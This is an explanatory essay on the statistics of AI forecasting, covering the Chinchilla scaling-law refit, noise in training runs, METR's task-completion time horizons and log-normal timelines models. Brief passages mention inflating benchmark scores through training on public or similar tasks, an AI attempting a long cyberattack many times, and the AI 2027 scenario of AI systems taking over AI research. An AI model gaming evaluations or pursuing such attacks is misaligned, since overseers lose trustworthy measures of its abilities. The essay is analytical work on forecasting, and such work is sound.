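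### The Chinchilla fit

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to work out how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. Two of their three methods gave a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which they used for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The third method, which fitted the formula above, gave about 70 tokens per parameter.

The third method also seemed very precise, giving a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent for the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the runs by reading the position and colour of each point in a published figure, and refitted the formula without the five outliers. They estimated the exponent at 0.513, with an 80% interval about 50 times as wide as the original. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, the original interval would have required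 about 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

One of the lead researchers on the original study later explained that the team had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of adding them up, and on that scale the optimiser stopped before it reached the best fit. It also stopped early on the resampled data sets used to calculate the confidence interval, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and looked more precise than they were. In the refit, the recommended ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

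Both fits used the same formula and the same Huber loss, so the assumed noise can't explain the difference between them. If developers divide compute optimally, the refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.88 at 10^26 FLOP. The original parameters predict the same loss at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute.

Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

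### Different curves that fit equally well

Running the optimiser to completion does not settle the forecast, because very different curves can fit the same runs. Let c be compute as a multiple of the smallest run, and suppose that the largest run has c = 1,000. Consider three curves:

- 1.70 + 1.80c^(−0.15)
- 1.65 + 1.85c^(−0.143)
- 1.50 + 2.00c^(−0.126)

Over the observed range, the second curve stays within 0.007 of the first and the third within 0.024, because their lower floors compensate for their slower declines. At 300 times the largest run's compute, however, the second curve reaches the first curve's loss with about two-thirds of the compute, and the third with about one-third.

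The ambiguity is much greater in real data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of 81 to 149 runs, including Chinchilla's and Llama 3's. They applied the standard fit to each set, then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the most optimistic and pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The search might have missed more extreme fits, so the true ranges could be wider.

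Some of this spread comes from poor optimisation. Mlodozeniec and Frei devised an algorithm that divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates the lowest total penalty possible in each box, and discards boxes that cannot contain the best fit. They used it to show that the standard fits had penalties between 2% and 180% above the minimum. With about 100 runs and independent noise, a fit 2% above the minimum is roughly at the edge of a 95% interval. A fit 180% above is far outside it, so a better optimiser would exclude some of the curves in the wider ranges.

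Some ambiguity would remain even with better optimisation. In an artificial example with ten runs and 2% noise, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose penalties were both within 1% of the minimum but whose compute forecasts differed by a factor of 75.

Forecasts far beyond the small runs can still succeed. The Marin Project, which produced one of the four data sets, trained seven larger models to check its own forecasts and titled its report "Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit". The wide ranges cover the outcomes that are consistent with the small runs alone.

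### How noisy are training runs?

Two runs of the same size differ because of their random seeds, which determine the initial weights and often the order of the training data. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter model with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats in its loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports at most 0.016 for models of 58 and 134 million parameters.

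On the curve that Ajroldi and colleagues fitted, a 1% increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.0009 nats at a budget of 10^21 FLOP. If large runs vary as much as the small one did, with a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, then one standard deviation changes the loss about as much as a 3% change in compute. Even a run with a loss five standard deviations below average would only match an average run with 17% more compute. A heavier tail would make such runs more common, but it would hardly change the case for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26.

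The noise isn't constant, however. Ajroldi and colleagues found that high learning rates or small batches made variation between seeds up to three times as large. The error from measuring loss on a finite set of text was smaller for larger models. They measured variation between seeds only at 50 million parameters, so we can't tell from their results how that variation changes with model size.

The noise assumption implied by the Huber loss also depends in practice on the size of the noise. At a loss of about 3, a standard deviation of 0.0027 is about 0.0009 in log loss. If the errors are normal, about three-quarters of them fall within the threshold of 0.001, where the Huber loss is the same as squared error. With a standard deviation of 0.016, about 85% fall outside it, and the fit behaves more like one using absolute error. *An Alternative Probabilistic Interpretation of the Huber Loss*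 (2019) argues for choosing the threshold based on the scale of the noise, but many researchers copy 0.001 from the Chinchilla paper.

Large outliers do occur, mostly as runs with unusually high loss. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found very little variation among runs of a 111-million-parameter model, except when a high, constant learning rate caused spikes from which some runs did not fully recover. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) added noise to the training data and found that two of four runs that differed only in their seed diverged, while none of 20 runs on clean data did. Nothing comparable makes a run's loss far lower than it should be, so a symmetric Student t curve would also misdescribe these outliers. Dropping failed runs after checking their training records is probably a better remedy.

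Three or five seeds are too few to measure the tail of the noise distribution, and many studies have no repeated runs at all. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), for instance, used one run for each combination of model and data size, all with the same seed. The closest test of a Student t distribution comes from work on Bayesian neural networks rather than scaling laws. *Rethinking Likelihood distributions* (2026) found that it improved these networks when samples were large or noise was prominent, while a normal distribution remained suitable for small samples with nearly normal noise. Scaling-law data sets are usually small. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers and found that most of those that reported the number of data points had fitted each law to fewer than 50.

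Bayesian methods address a different part of the problem by giving a range of forecasts instead of one curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) recommends this, arguing that it is too risky to base spending decisions on a single estimate. The range still depends on prior assumptions about which curves are plausible.

### Tail, formula or optimiser?

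If a formula is right, its residuals should look like random variation between runs. *Predictable Scale* (2025) uses this as a check when building a new scaling law. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), a study of training on hardware that makes errors, applied an old and a new formula to the same kind of data. The old formula's residuals followed a clear curve as model size increased, while the new formula, which adds a curvature term, left residuals about as large as the variation between runs.

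Ajroldi and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary training. Under the standard formula, the residuals rose with the amount of data for small models and fell for large ones. They therefore tried a formula that lets model size and data interact:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k at about 0.41, the typical error on a larger model left out of the fit fell from 0.0174 to 0.0056, or from about six times the measured seed noise to about twice. The estimate of E also fell from 1.42 to 1.03, although the estimate of 1.42 had a standard error of 0.25. The two formulas therefore disagree most about the distant future, where E makes up most of the predicted loss.

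*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) compared several formulas by fitting each to training runs that used less compute and predicting the runs that used the most. On the Chinchilla data, the standard formula's typical error was 2.3%, while one alternative's was 6.7%. The paper's own formula, which limits how high the loss can go and allows for overfitting, had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests across nine data sets, and its error was typically about two-thirds of the best competitor's. Every formula was fitted with the same Huber loss, so the differences in error come from the formulas rather than from different noise assumptions.

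Li and colleagues tested the noise assumption most directly, by refitting three data sets with squared error, absolute error and two versions of the Huber loss. The recommended model sizes varied widely with the choice of loss, but less than when the researchers changed many other parts of the procedure. For example, the recommendation could depend on which runs they included. Above 10^22 FLOP, fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter led to a recommendation of fewer than 18, while fitting only runs with at least 22 led to a recommendation of more than 22.

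The shape of the noise's tails is therefore the smallest of the three sources of error in forecasts of loss. Optimisation error can be the largest, as the Chinchilla case shows, but it is the easiest to correct. Once it is corrected, the main uncertainty is which formula holds beyond the observed runs, and more runs of the same sizes do little to resolve this. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far it is safe to extrapolate. Ajroldi and colleagues consider their own laws reliable over roughly one order of magnitude.

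### From loss to test scores

A forecast of loss does not say whether a model can write malware or pass a biology exam, so forecasters need a second curve that links scale to test scores. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the usual choice is S-shaped. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give each model several hidden skills that depend on its size and training data. The expected score on a test is

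g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−η)),

where η is a weighted sum of the skills plus a constant for the test, and g is the score from guessing, such as 0.25 with four options. Actual scores vary around this value according to a beta distribution, so their noise is bounded.

Noise in test scores matters much more than noise in the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters using eight seeds and found that accuracy on many tests varied greatly, although the loss was fairly stable. Averaging over tests reduces this variation. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score of the ordinary models varied by only 0.5 percentage points across three seeds, while their score on one grammar test varied by 1.6. Some tests are also harder to fit. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found larger errors and more variation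 on a reasoning test than on tests of knowledge.

The tail of the S-curve matters most when current models almost always fail, as they often do with dangerous capabilities. The table assumes that guessing never works and that skill rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. It shows how many more tenfold increases each curve predicts before a model scores 50%, given its last two scores.

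| S-curve | After scores of 1% and 2% | After scores of 20% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Logistic | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Cauchy | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The choice of curve makes little difference once scores reach 20% or 30%, but at 1% or 2% it can determine whether a danger seems one model generation away or out of reach. Sampling error adds to the problem. If the second model answered 15 of 1,000 questions correctly instead of 20, the logistic forecast would rise from 5.5 tenfold increases to about 10.

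Evaluators can reduce this dependence by giving credit for partial success, which moves scores out of the tail. Li and colleagues describe a dispute over abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in large models. Some of the apparent jumps became smooth trends when researchers counted the errors in each answer instead of marking it right or wrong. Measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, the subject of the next section, also avoids relying on a test that nearly every model fails.

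Compute thresholds also depend on how much developers differ in skill. Cai and colleagues assume that differences in skill between model families, such as Llama and Qwen, are normally distributed after accounting for size and data. Suppose each standard deviation of skill reduces the compute a family needs by a factor of three. A family three standard deviations above average would then need only one twenty-seventh of the compute to match an average family. One family in 740 would be at least this efficient under a normal curve, compared with one in 145 under a Student t with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. A regulator who wants a threshold to catch even unusually efficient developers has to assume how common they are, and there are too few model families to test that assumption.

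## Does the measured length of tasks AI can complete depend on the logistic curve?

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress in human working time. It tests each model on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. METR makes this estimate by fitting a logistic curve, the same shape that turns gaps in preference scores into win rates. For the strongest models of early 2026, replacing the logistic with another reasonable curve moved the 50% horizon by up to about a third and the 80% horizon by up to a factor of two. The choice of curve almost entirely determines a 99% horizon, but it barely affects the finding that horizons have grown quickly.

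### From test results to a horizon

METR publishes its results on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers models released since 2019. The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. METR times several skilled people on a task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

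For each model, METR assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

which is the logistic curve applied to β(ln h − ln t). The fit chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, with less weight on tasks from large families. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

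- p horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)
- 80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

Two numbers therefore determine the whole curve, and a model's results on long tasks affect its estimated reliability on short ones. Suppose a new version improves only on long tasks, so that h rises from 12 to 15 hours and β falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Its 80% horizon drops from 1.2 hours to 56 minutes, although it has become no worse at any task. METR acknowledged this problem in a January 2026 note by Thomas Kwa on the measure's limitations. Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

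### The same model under five curves

The table shows a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The first four curves have the same slope at 12 hours as a logistic with β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The last column gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person 1,200 hours, or about 30 working weeks.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 1,200 hours |
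|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.3 hours | 90 seconds | 4% |
| Logistic | 1.2 hours | 20 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull | 52 minutes | 2 seconds | 0.6% |
| Cauchy | 39 minutes | Effectively zero | 14% |
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | Effectively zero |

The constant-hazard model comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggested in 2025 that an AI agent might have the same chance of making a mistake that makes it fail the task in every minute of the task, measured in human time. The chance of success is then 2^(−t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. If h is 12 hours, the chance of success halves with every additional 12 hours. The model has no separate slope parameter, so the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it.

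The Weibull curve generalises the constant-hazard curve to 2^(−(t/h)^κ). If κ is below 1, the hazard, or risk of a fatal mistake, falls as the task goes on. Matching the logistic's slope in the table requires a κ of 0.43. For Opus 4.6, METR's logistic fit gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. Even double that figure is well below the 3.9 hours that a constant hazard implies, so a falling hazard describes this model better than a constant one.

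The hazard can appear to fall because some tasks are safer than others, even if agents don't become more careful as they work. A mix of easy and resistant prompts slows an attacker who keeps trying in the same way. If hazard rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks, the average chance of success is exactly 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's logistic with a slope of 1. The constant-hazard model can therefore be right for single tasks while the logistic model is right for a mixed collection.

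Because the logistic curve uses the logarithm of task length, its predicted chance of success on long tasks falls only as the power law (h/t)^β. It therefore gives the model a 6% chance on a 30-week project, while a constant hazard rate gives it practically none. This difference matters more than the 80% horizon to someone worried about a long cyberattack that an AI could attempt many times, but METR's tasks are too short to show which prediction is right.

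### Why failures on easy tasks raised the 50% horizon

In March 2026, METR published an audit of its own modelling choices by the statistician Alexander Barry. The audit followed the discovery that the fitting procedure mistakenly penalised the square of each model's slope. This is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any results, that slopes are normally distributed around zero. The penalty made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

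The audit found a more lasting problem with very easy tasks. Maximum likelihood penalizes a curve by −ln q for each result to which it gave probability q. A failure on a task that the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success adds 6.9 to the penalty, ten times as much as a failure at even odds. Models do occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the large penalties for those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which gives easy tasks a lower chance of success. A shallower curve also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain it, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

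METR demonstrated the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Among the models in the audit, only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by a large amount, probably because it was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the test.

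The alternatives in the audit handled failures on easy tasks in several ways. A Cauchy curve has a thick tail, so it gives such failures a higher probability than the logistic does. A "reliability ceiling" multiplies the logistic by 0.995, which leaves at least a 0.5% chance of failure on any task. METR also tried a Weibull curve, a single slope shared by all models, and fits that minimise squared error, which limits the penalty for any single failure to 1. Other methods, including local regression and rolling averages, smoothed the observed success rates without assuming an S-shape.

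For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. The estimates for most other models changed less. The alternatives tended to lower the 50% horizon of recent models and raise the 80% horizon. The Cauchy has the lower 80% horizon in the table above, but that table holds the central slope fixed. In a real fit, a curve that allows for failures on easy tasks can be steeper in the middle, which can raise its 80% horizon. With twice the central slope, the Cauchy's 80% horizon in the table would be 2.8 hours instead of 39 minutes.

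METR then tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The logistic with a shared slope did best on both squared error and log loss, probably because it has fewer parameters to estimate. Local regression, the Weibull and most of the other logistic fits came close, but the Cauchy fits did not. These results therefore give no reason to prefer the heaviest tail and little basis for choosing among the other methods. Using the shared slope lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 8.4 hours, which is among the largest changes produced by any of the alternatives.

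### Errors in the human times

The fit treats each task's length as exact, although people differ greatly in how long they take. METR modelled a recorded time as the true length multiplied by log-normal noise. Under that model, 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. Averaging several attempts reduces the noise, but according to a statistician who works with METR, only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had any successful human attempts.

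This kind of noise biases the horizons even if task times are as likely to be overestimated as underestimated. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times were overestimated, so a model that solves them appears to handle longer work than it does. This raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Noise also mixes short tasks with long ones at every recorded length, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon.

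METR estimated the size of the bias with a method called SIMEX. It added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6 in hours. Most of the unadjusted figures are approximate because they were calculated from the adjusted ones and METR's rounded percentage changes.

| Method | 50% horizon | 50%, adjusted for noise | 80% horizon | 80%, adjusted for noise |
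|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The highest 50% horizon in the table is 43% above the lowest before the adjustment and 15% above it afterwards. Much of the apparent disagreement between curves therefore came from their different responses to errors in the task lengths. Correcting for those errors also changes the logistic estimate more than switching to any of the other curves does.

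The size of the correction is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by between 0% and 150%. In its summary, METR says the true reduction in the 50% horizons of leading models could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, which treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

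METR reports that a log-normal distribution fitted repeated human attempts reasonably well on a Q-Q plot. This is weaker support for using it for the expert estimates, whose occasional errors may be larger. With log-normal noise, about 3% of estimates would be wrong by a factor of ten or more. With a Student t distribution that has three degrees of freedom on the logarithmic scale and the same 80% range, the share would be 7%. Among 25 long tasks without human times, we would expect at most one such error under the log-normal and one or two under the Student t. Even one could matter, because so few tasks determine the top end of the scale.

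### The choice of tasks

METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of curve. Its confidence intervals include this uncertainty because it computes them by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), and every estimate in the table above lies inside it.

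A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon, as a check for leaked answers shows. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 12 hours to 7.2. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Removing the public tasks and applying the SIMEX correction lowers the logistic estimate to 5.3 hours, which is less than half the published figure and at the bottom of the confidence interval.

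shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, had raised a similar concern a few months earlier. At that time the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in METR's data. The topics were public, so a developer could improve its score by training on similar work, perhaps without intending to. METR (2026) later increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

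Resampling can't correct for kinds of work that the test omits. METR reports in its limitations note that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Every change of curve in the audit had a far smaller effect.

### Are tasks of the same length equally hard?

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalysed the same results with a Bayesian item-response model, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. In this model, each task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a normally distributed deviation. The deviations were large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

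Because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. What Moss calls the typical horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of all tasks. The marginal horizon is shorter, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it. Suppose half of one-hour tasks are of average difficulty for a model, which has an 80% chance on each. If its chance is 30% on a harder quarter and 97% on an easier quarter, its overall success rate is 72%, so its marginal horizon is less than an hour. At a 50% success rate, the gains and losses cancel and the two horizons are equal.

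Moss argued that METR reports the typical horizon and so overstates reliable performance by roughly a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's published 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Moss estimated 21 minutes for the typical horizon and 0.8 minutes for the marginal horizon.

Kwa replied for METR that its method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length, easy and hard together, so the variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. For a later model, Kwa gave a horizon of 42 minutes by METR's method, 110 minutes by Moss's typical definition, and 5 minutes by the marginal one. Moss conceded that METR's method does not measure typical tasks, but thought it did not quite measure the marginal horizon either.

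The METR statistician who had counted the human times had built a separate Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition. Its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long. The statistician guessed that Moss had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, which would exaggerate the variation. Moss agreed that this was plausible. The marginal horizon is the right one for predicting success on a random task, but using it does not imply that METR's figures are ten times too high.

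The statistical model also assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In a larger study, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced that line with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

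Nguyen and Fithian's two new statistical models had better average scores than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy they used. Most of the improvement came from AI models of GPT-4's era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves were nearly the same. This is reassuring about the straight line, but it is little evidence about the tails, because Nguyen and Fithian kept the logistic link and changed only its inputs.

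Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. If they were independent, a model would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. As with related questions on a safety test, eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight independent attempts would.

### Has the sensitivity grown?

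METR said in its audit that the horizons became more sensitive to analysis choices while the early 2026 suite was in use. Correcting for noise in task lengths made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, but changed Opus 4.6's a lot. The upper end of METR's error bars had historically been about four times the lower end, but it was 11 times the lower end for Opus 4.5 and 12 times for Opus 4.6. The main cause was that the suite had few tasks left that the models could fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

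*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of 20 November, concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The updated suite includes tasks with much longer estimated times. The models still fell short of people on work that requires judgement rather than a checkable answer.

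Testing longer tasks should make the 50% horizon less dependent on the curve, because the point where success falls below one half would no longer have to be extrapolated. But human times for week-long tasks are expensive to collect, so more of the task lengths are likely to be estimates, and the horizon would then depend more on how accurate those estimates are. Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody can assume in advance that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line beyond the tasks already tested.

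Adding longer tasks also doesn't help measure high-reliability horizons. METR estimates in its limitations note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which agrees with the rule of three. Fewer than 1% of those tasks could be allowed to be broken or unfair. If 2% were, no model could pass 99% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. A developer who needs 99% reliability before handing over a job therefore can't find that horizon by putting 0.99 into METR's formula.

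Even the 80% horizon may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because Naam estimated the newest models' METR horizons from their scores on a separate capability index, or because some of the companies' tasks were impossible for anyone. But changing the curve changes an 80% horizon only by a factor of about two, so most of a 33-fold gap must have another cause, and the messiness of real work is the obvious candidate.

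### How fast are horizons growing?

The growth rate is much more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertain human times, failed human attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every task length by the same number shifts the whole trend up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

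An error confined to long tasks, by contrast, can change the recent doubling time substantially. Suppose the leading horizon appears to grow from 5 to 40 hours in a year, doubling every four months. If the lengths of the longest tasks are overestimated by a factor of two, the true final horizon is 20 hours and the doubling time is six months. The same mistake hardly affects the trend since 2019, because growth from about 2 seconds to 40 hours is 16 doublings, and halving the final horizon leaves 15. METR's limitations note acknowledges this problem in its own data, crediting a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the warning that errors in long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may also have given harder tasks to faster people, a related bias that the public data can't rule out.

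That acceleration is the main evidence for growth faster than exponential. METR's long-run trend was one doubling every six to seven months. Moss puts the doubling time in the newer data at about four months, and Faisal reports 3.6 months for the latest update. A steadily accelerating curve would produce these falling doubling times, but so would two exponentials, with the faster one starting around the time developers began training models to reason at length.

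Moss fitted four growth curves to the results available at the end of 2025. On a logarithmic scale, one was a straight line, which means exponential growth, two bent upwards, and one levelled off. The curves predicted held-out results almost equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. The levelling curve almost never reached a horizon of one working month. Kwa objected that the data going back to 2019 should favour the straight line or a slight upward bend. When Moss added the older AI models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, though none fitted the change in growth rate well.

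Results since then suggest that the trend was not about to level off. The longest horizon available to Moss was only hours long, and a year later it is about a working week. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the leading 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Comparing results across two versions of the test is rough, but only a very large error in the new task lengths could make a plateau look like this much growth.

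The same results don't show whether growth is exponential or faster. Suppose one trend doubles every 3.6 months, while another takes 3.6 months to double the first time and 10% less time for each doubling after that. After two doublings, the second trend is only 11 days ahead, much less than the usual gap between major model releases. But in 36 months the first trend doubles ten times, while the second would double infinitely many times. Forecasters who extrapolate horizons to years of human work have to choose between curves like these, and whether they use a logistic or a Weibull has almost no effect on that choice.

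## Do forecasts of when powerful AI arrives depend on a bell curve over logarithms?

Forecasting when powerful AI will arrive requires quantities that nobody has measured, such as how many months AI systems will take to learn to work without feedback. Forecasters usually estimate an 80% interval for each quantity, fit a log-normal distribution to it, and run thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from these distributions. The log-normal is less neutral than it seems, because it fills in what the interval leaves out, including the chance of very early and very late dates, about which the forecaster has given no opinion.

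### From a range to a distribution

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that powerful AI will arrive between 2 and 32 years from now, with 10% on either side. A normal curve over years fitted to this range would put 7% of the probability on dates in the past. A log-normal curve puts none there, and it treats overestimating and underestimating the wait by a factor of two as equally likely. Its standard deviation in natural logarithms is ln(32/2)/2.563, or 1.08, where 2.563 is the width of the middle 80% of a standard normal curve.

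The table compares it with two other curves over the logarithm of time, fitted to the same range.

| Curve over log time | Median | Mean | Within 1 year | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (log-normal time) | 8 years | 14.4 years | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.0004% |
| Logistic | 8 years | 17.3 years | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 8 years | Infinite | 4.6% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

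All three curves match the forecaster's two numbers exactly. The last has an infinite mean, whatever its degrees of freedom, because the waiting time is the exponential of a quantity with a power-law tail.

The median is the same in every row only because all three curves are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, which puts the median at 8, the geometric mean of 2 and 32. The normal curve over years has a median of 17. A forecaster who wants a reliable median should state it rather than have software calculate it from a range.

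Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses an internal poll to estimate one of its inputs, which is how many times as much text a human judge needs as an ideal judge to tell human writing from a machine's. Epoch AI gives this input a log-normal distribution with a median of 53, a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. The mean is about 200, nearly four times the median, and depends heavily on values far above any in the poll's summary.

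### Logarithms of compute instead of years

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an influential forecast based on "biological anchors". Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and put a probability distribution over the logarithm of that amount. The forecast date depended on how fast spending would grow and how fast hardware and algorithms would improve. The median date was about 2050.

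If effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a constant factor each year, the time until powerful AI arrives is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of required to current effective compute. A bell curve over the logarithm of required compute therefore gives a normal, light-tailed distribution of arrival dates. A bell curve over the logarithm of years instead gives a log-normal distribution, which has a heavier right tail.

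Suppose the effective compute needed for powerful AI is normally distributed on a log scale, with a median eight orders of magnitude above today's level and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the median wait is 16 years, and there is a 1% chance of waiting more than 30. If a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same 80% interval replaces the normal, the wait that has a 1% chance of being exceeded rises from 30 years to 37. If effective compute instead grows by a full order of magnitude a year, all these waits halve.

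These forecasts have changed as the growth rates changed. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Tom Davidson's model kept her approach to the compute requirement but added the effect of AI on research, and it originally predicted 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and his model with updated inputs gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

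### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. To support the scenario, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 2027 with one method and 2028 with another, and Jurkovic's was 2027 with both.

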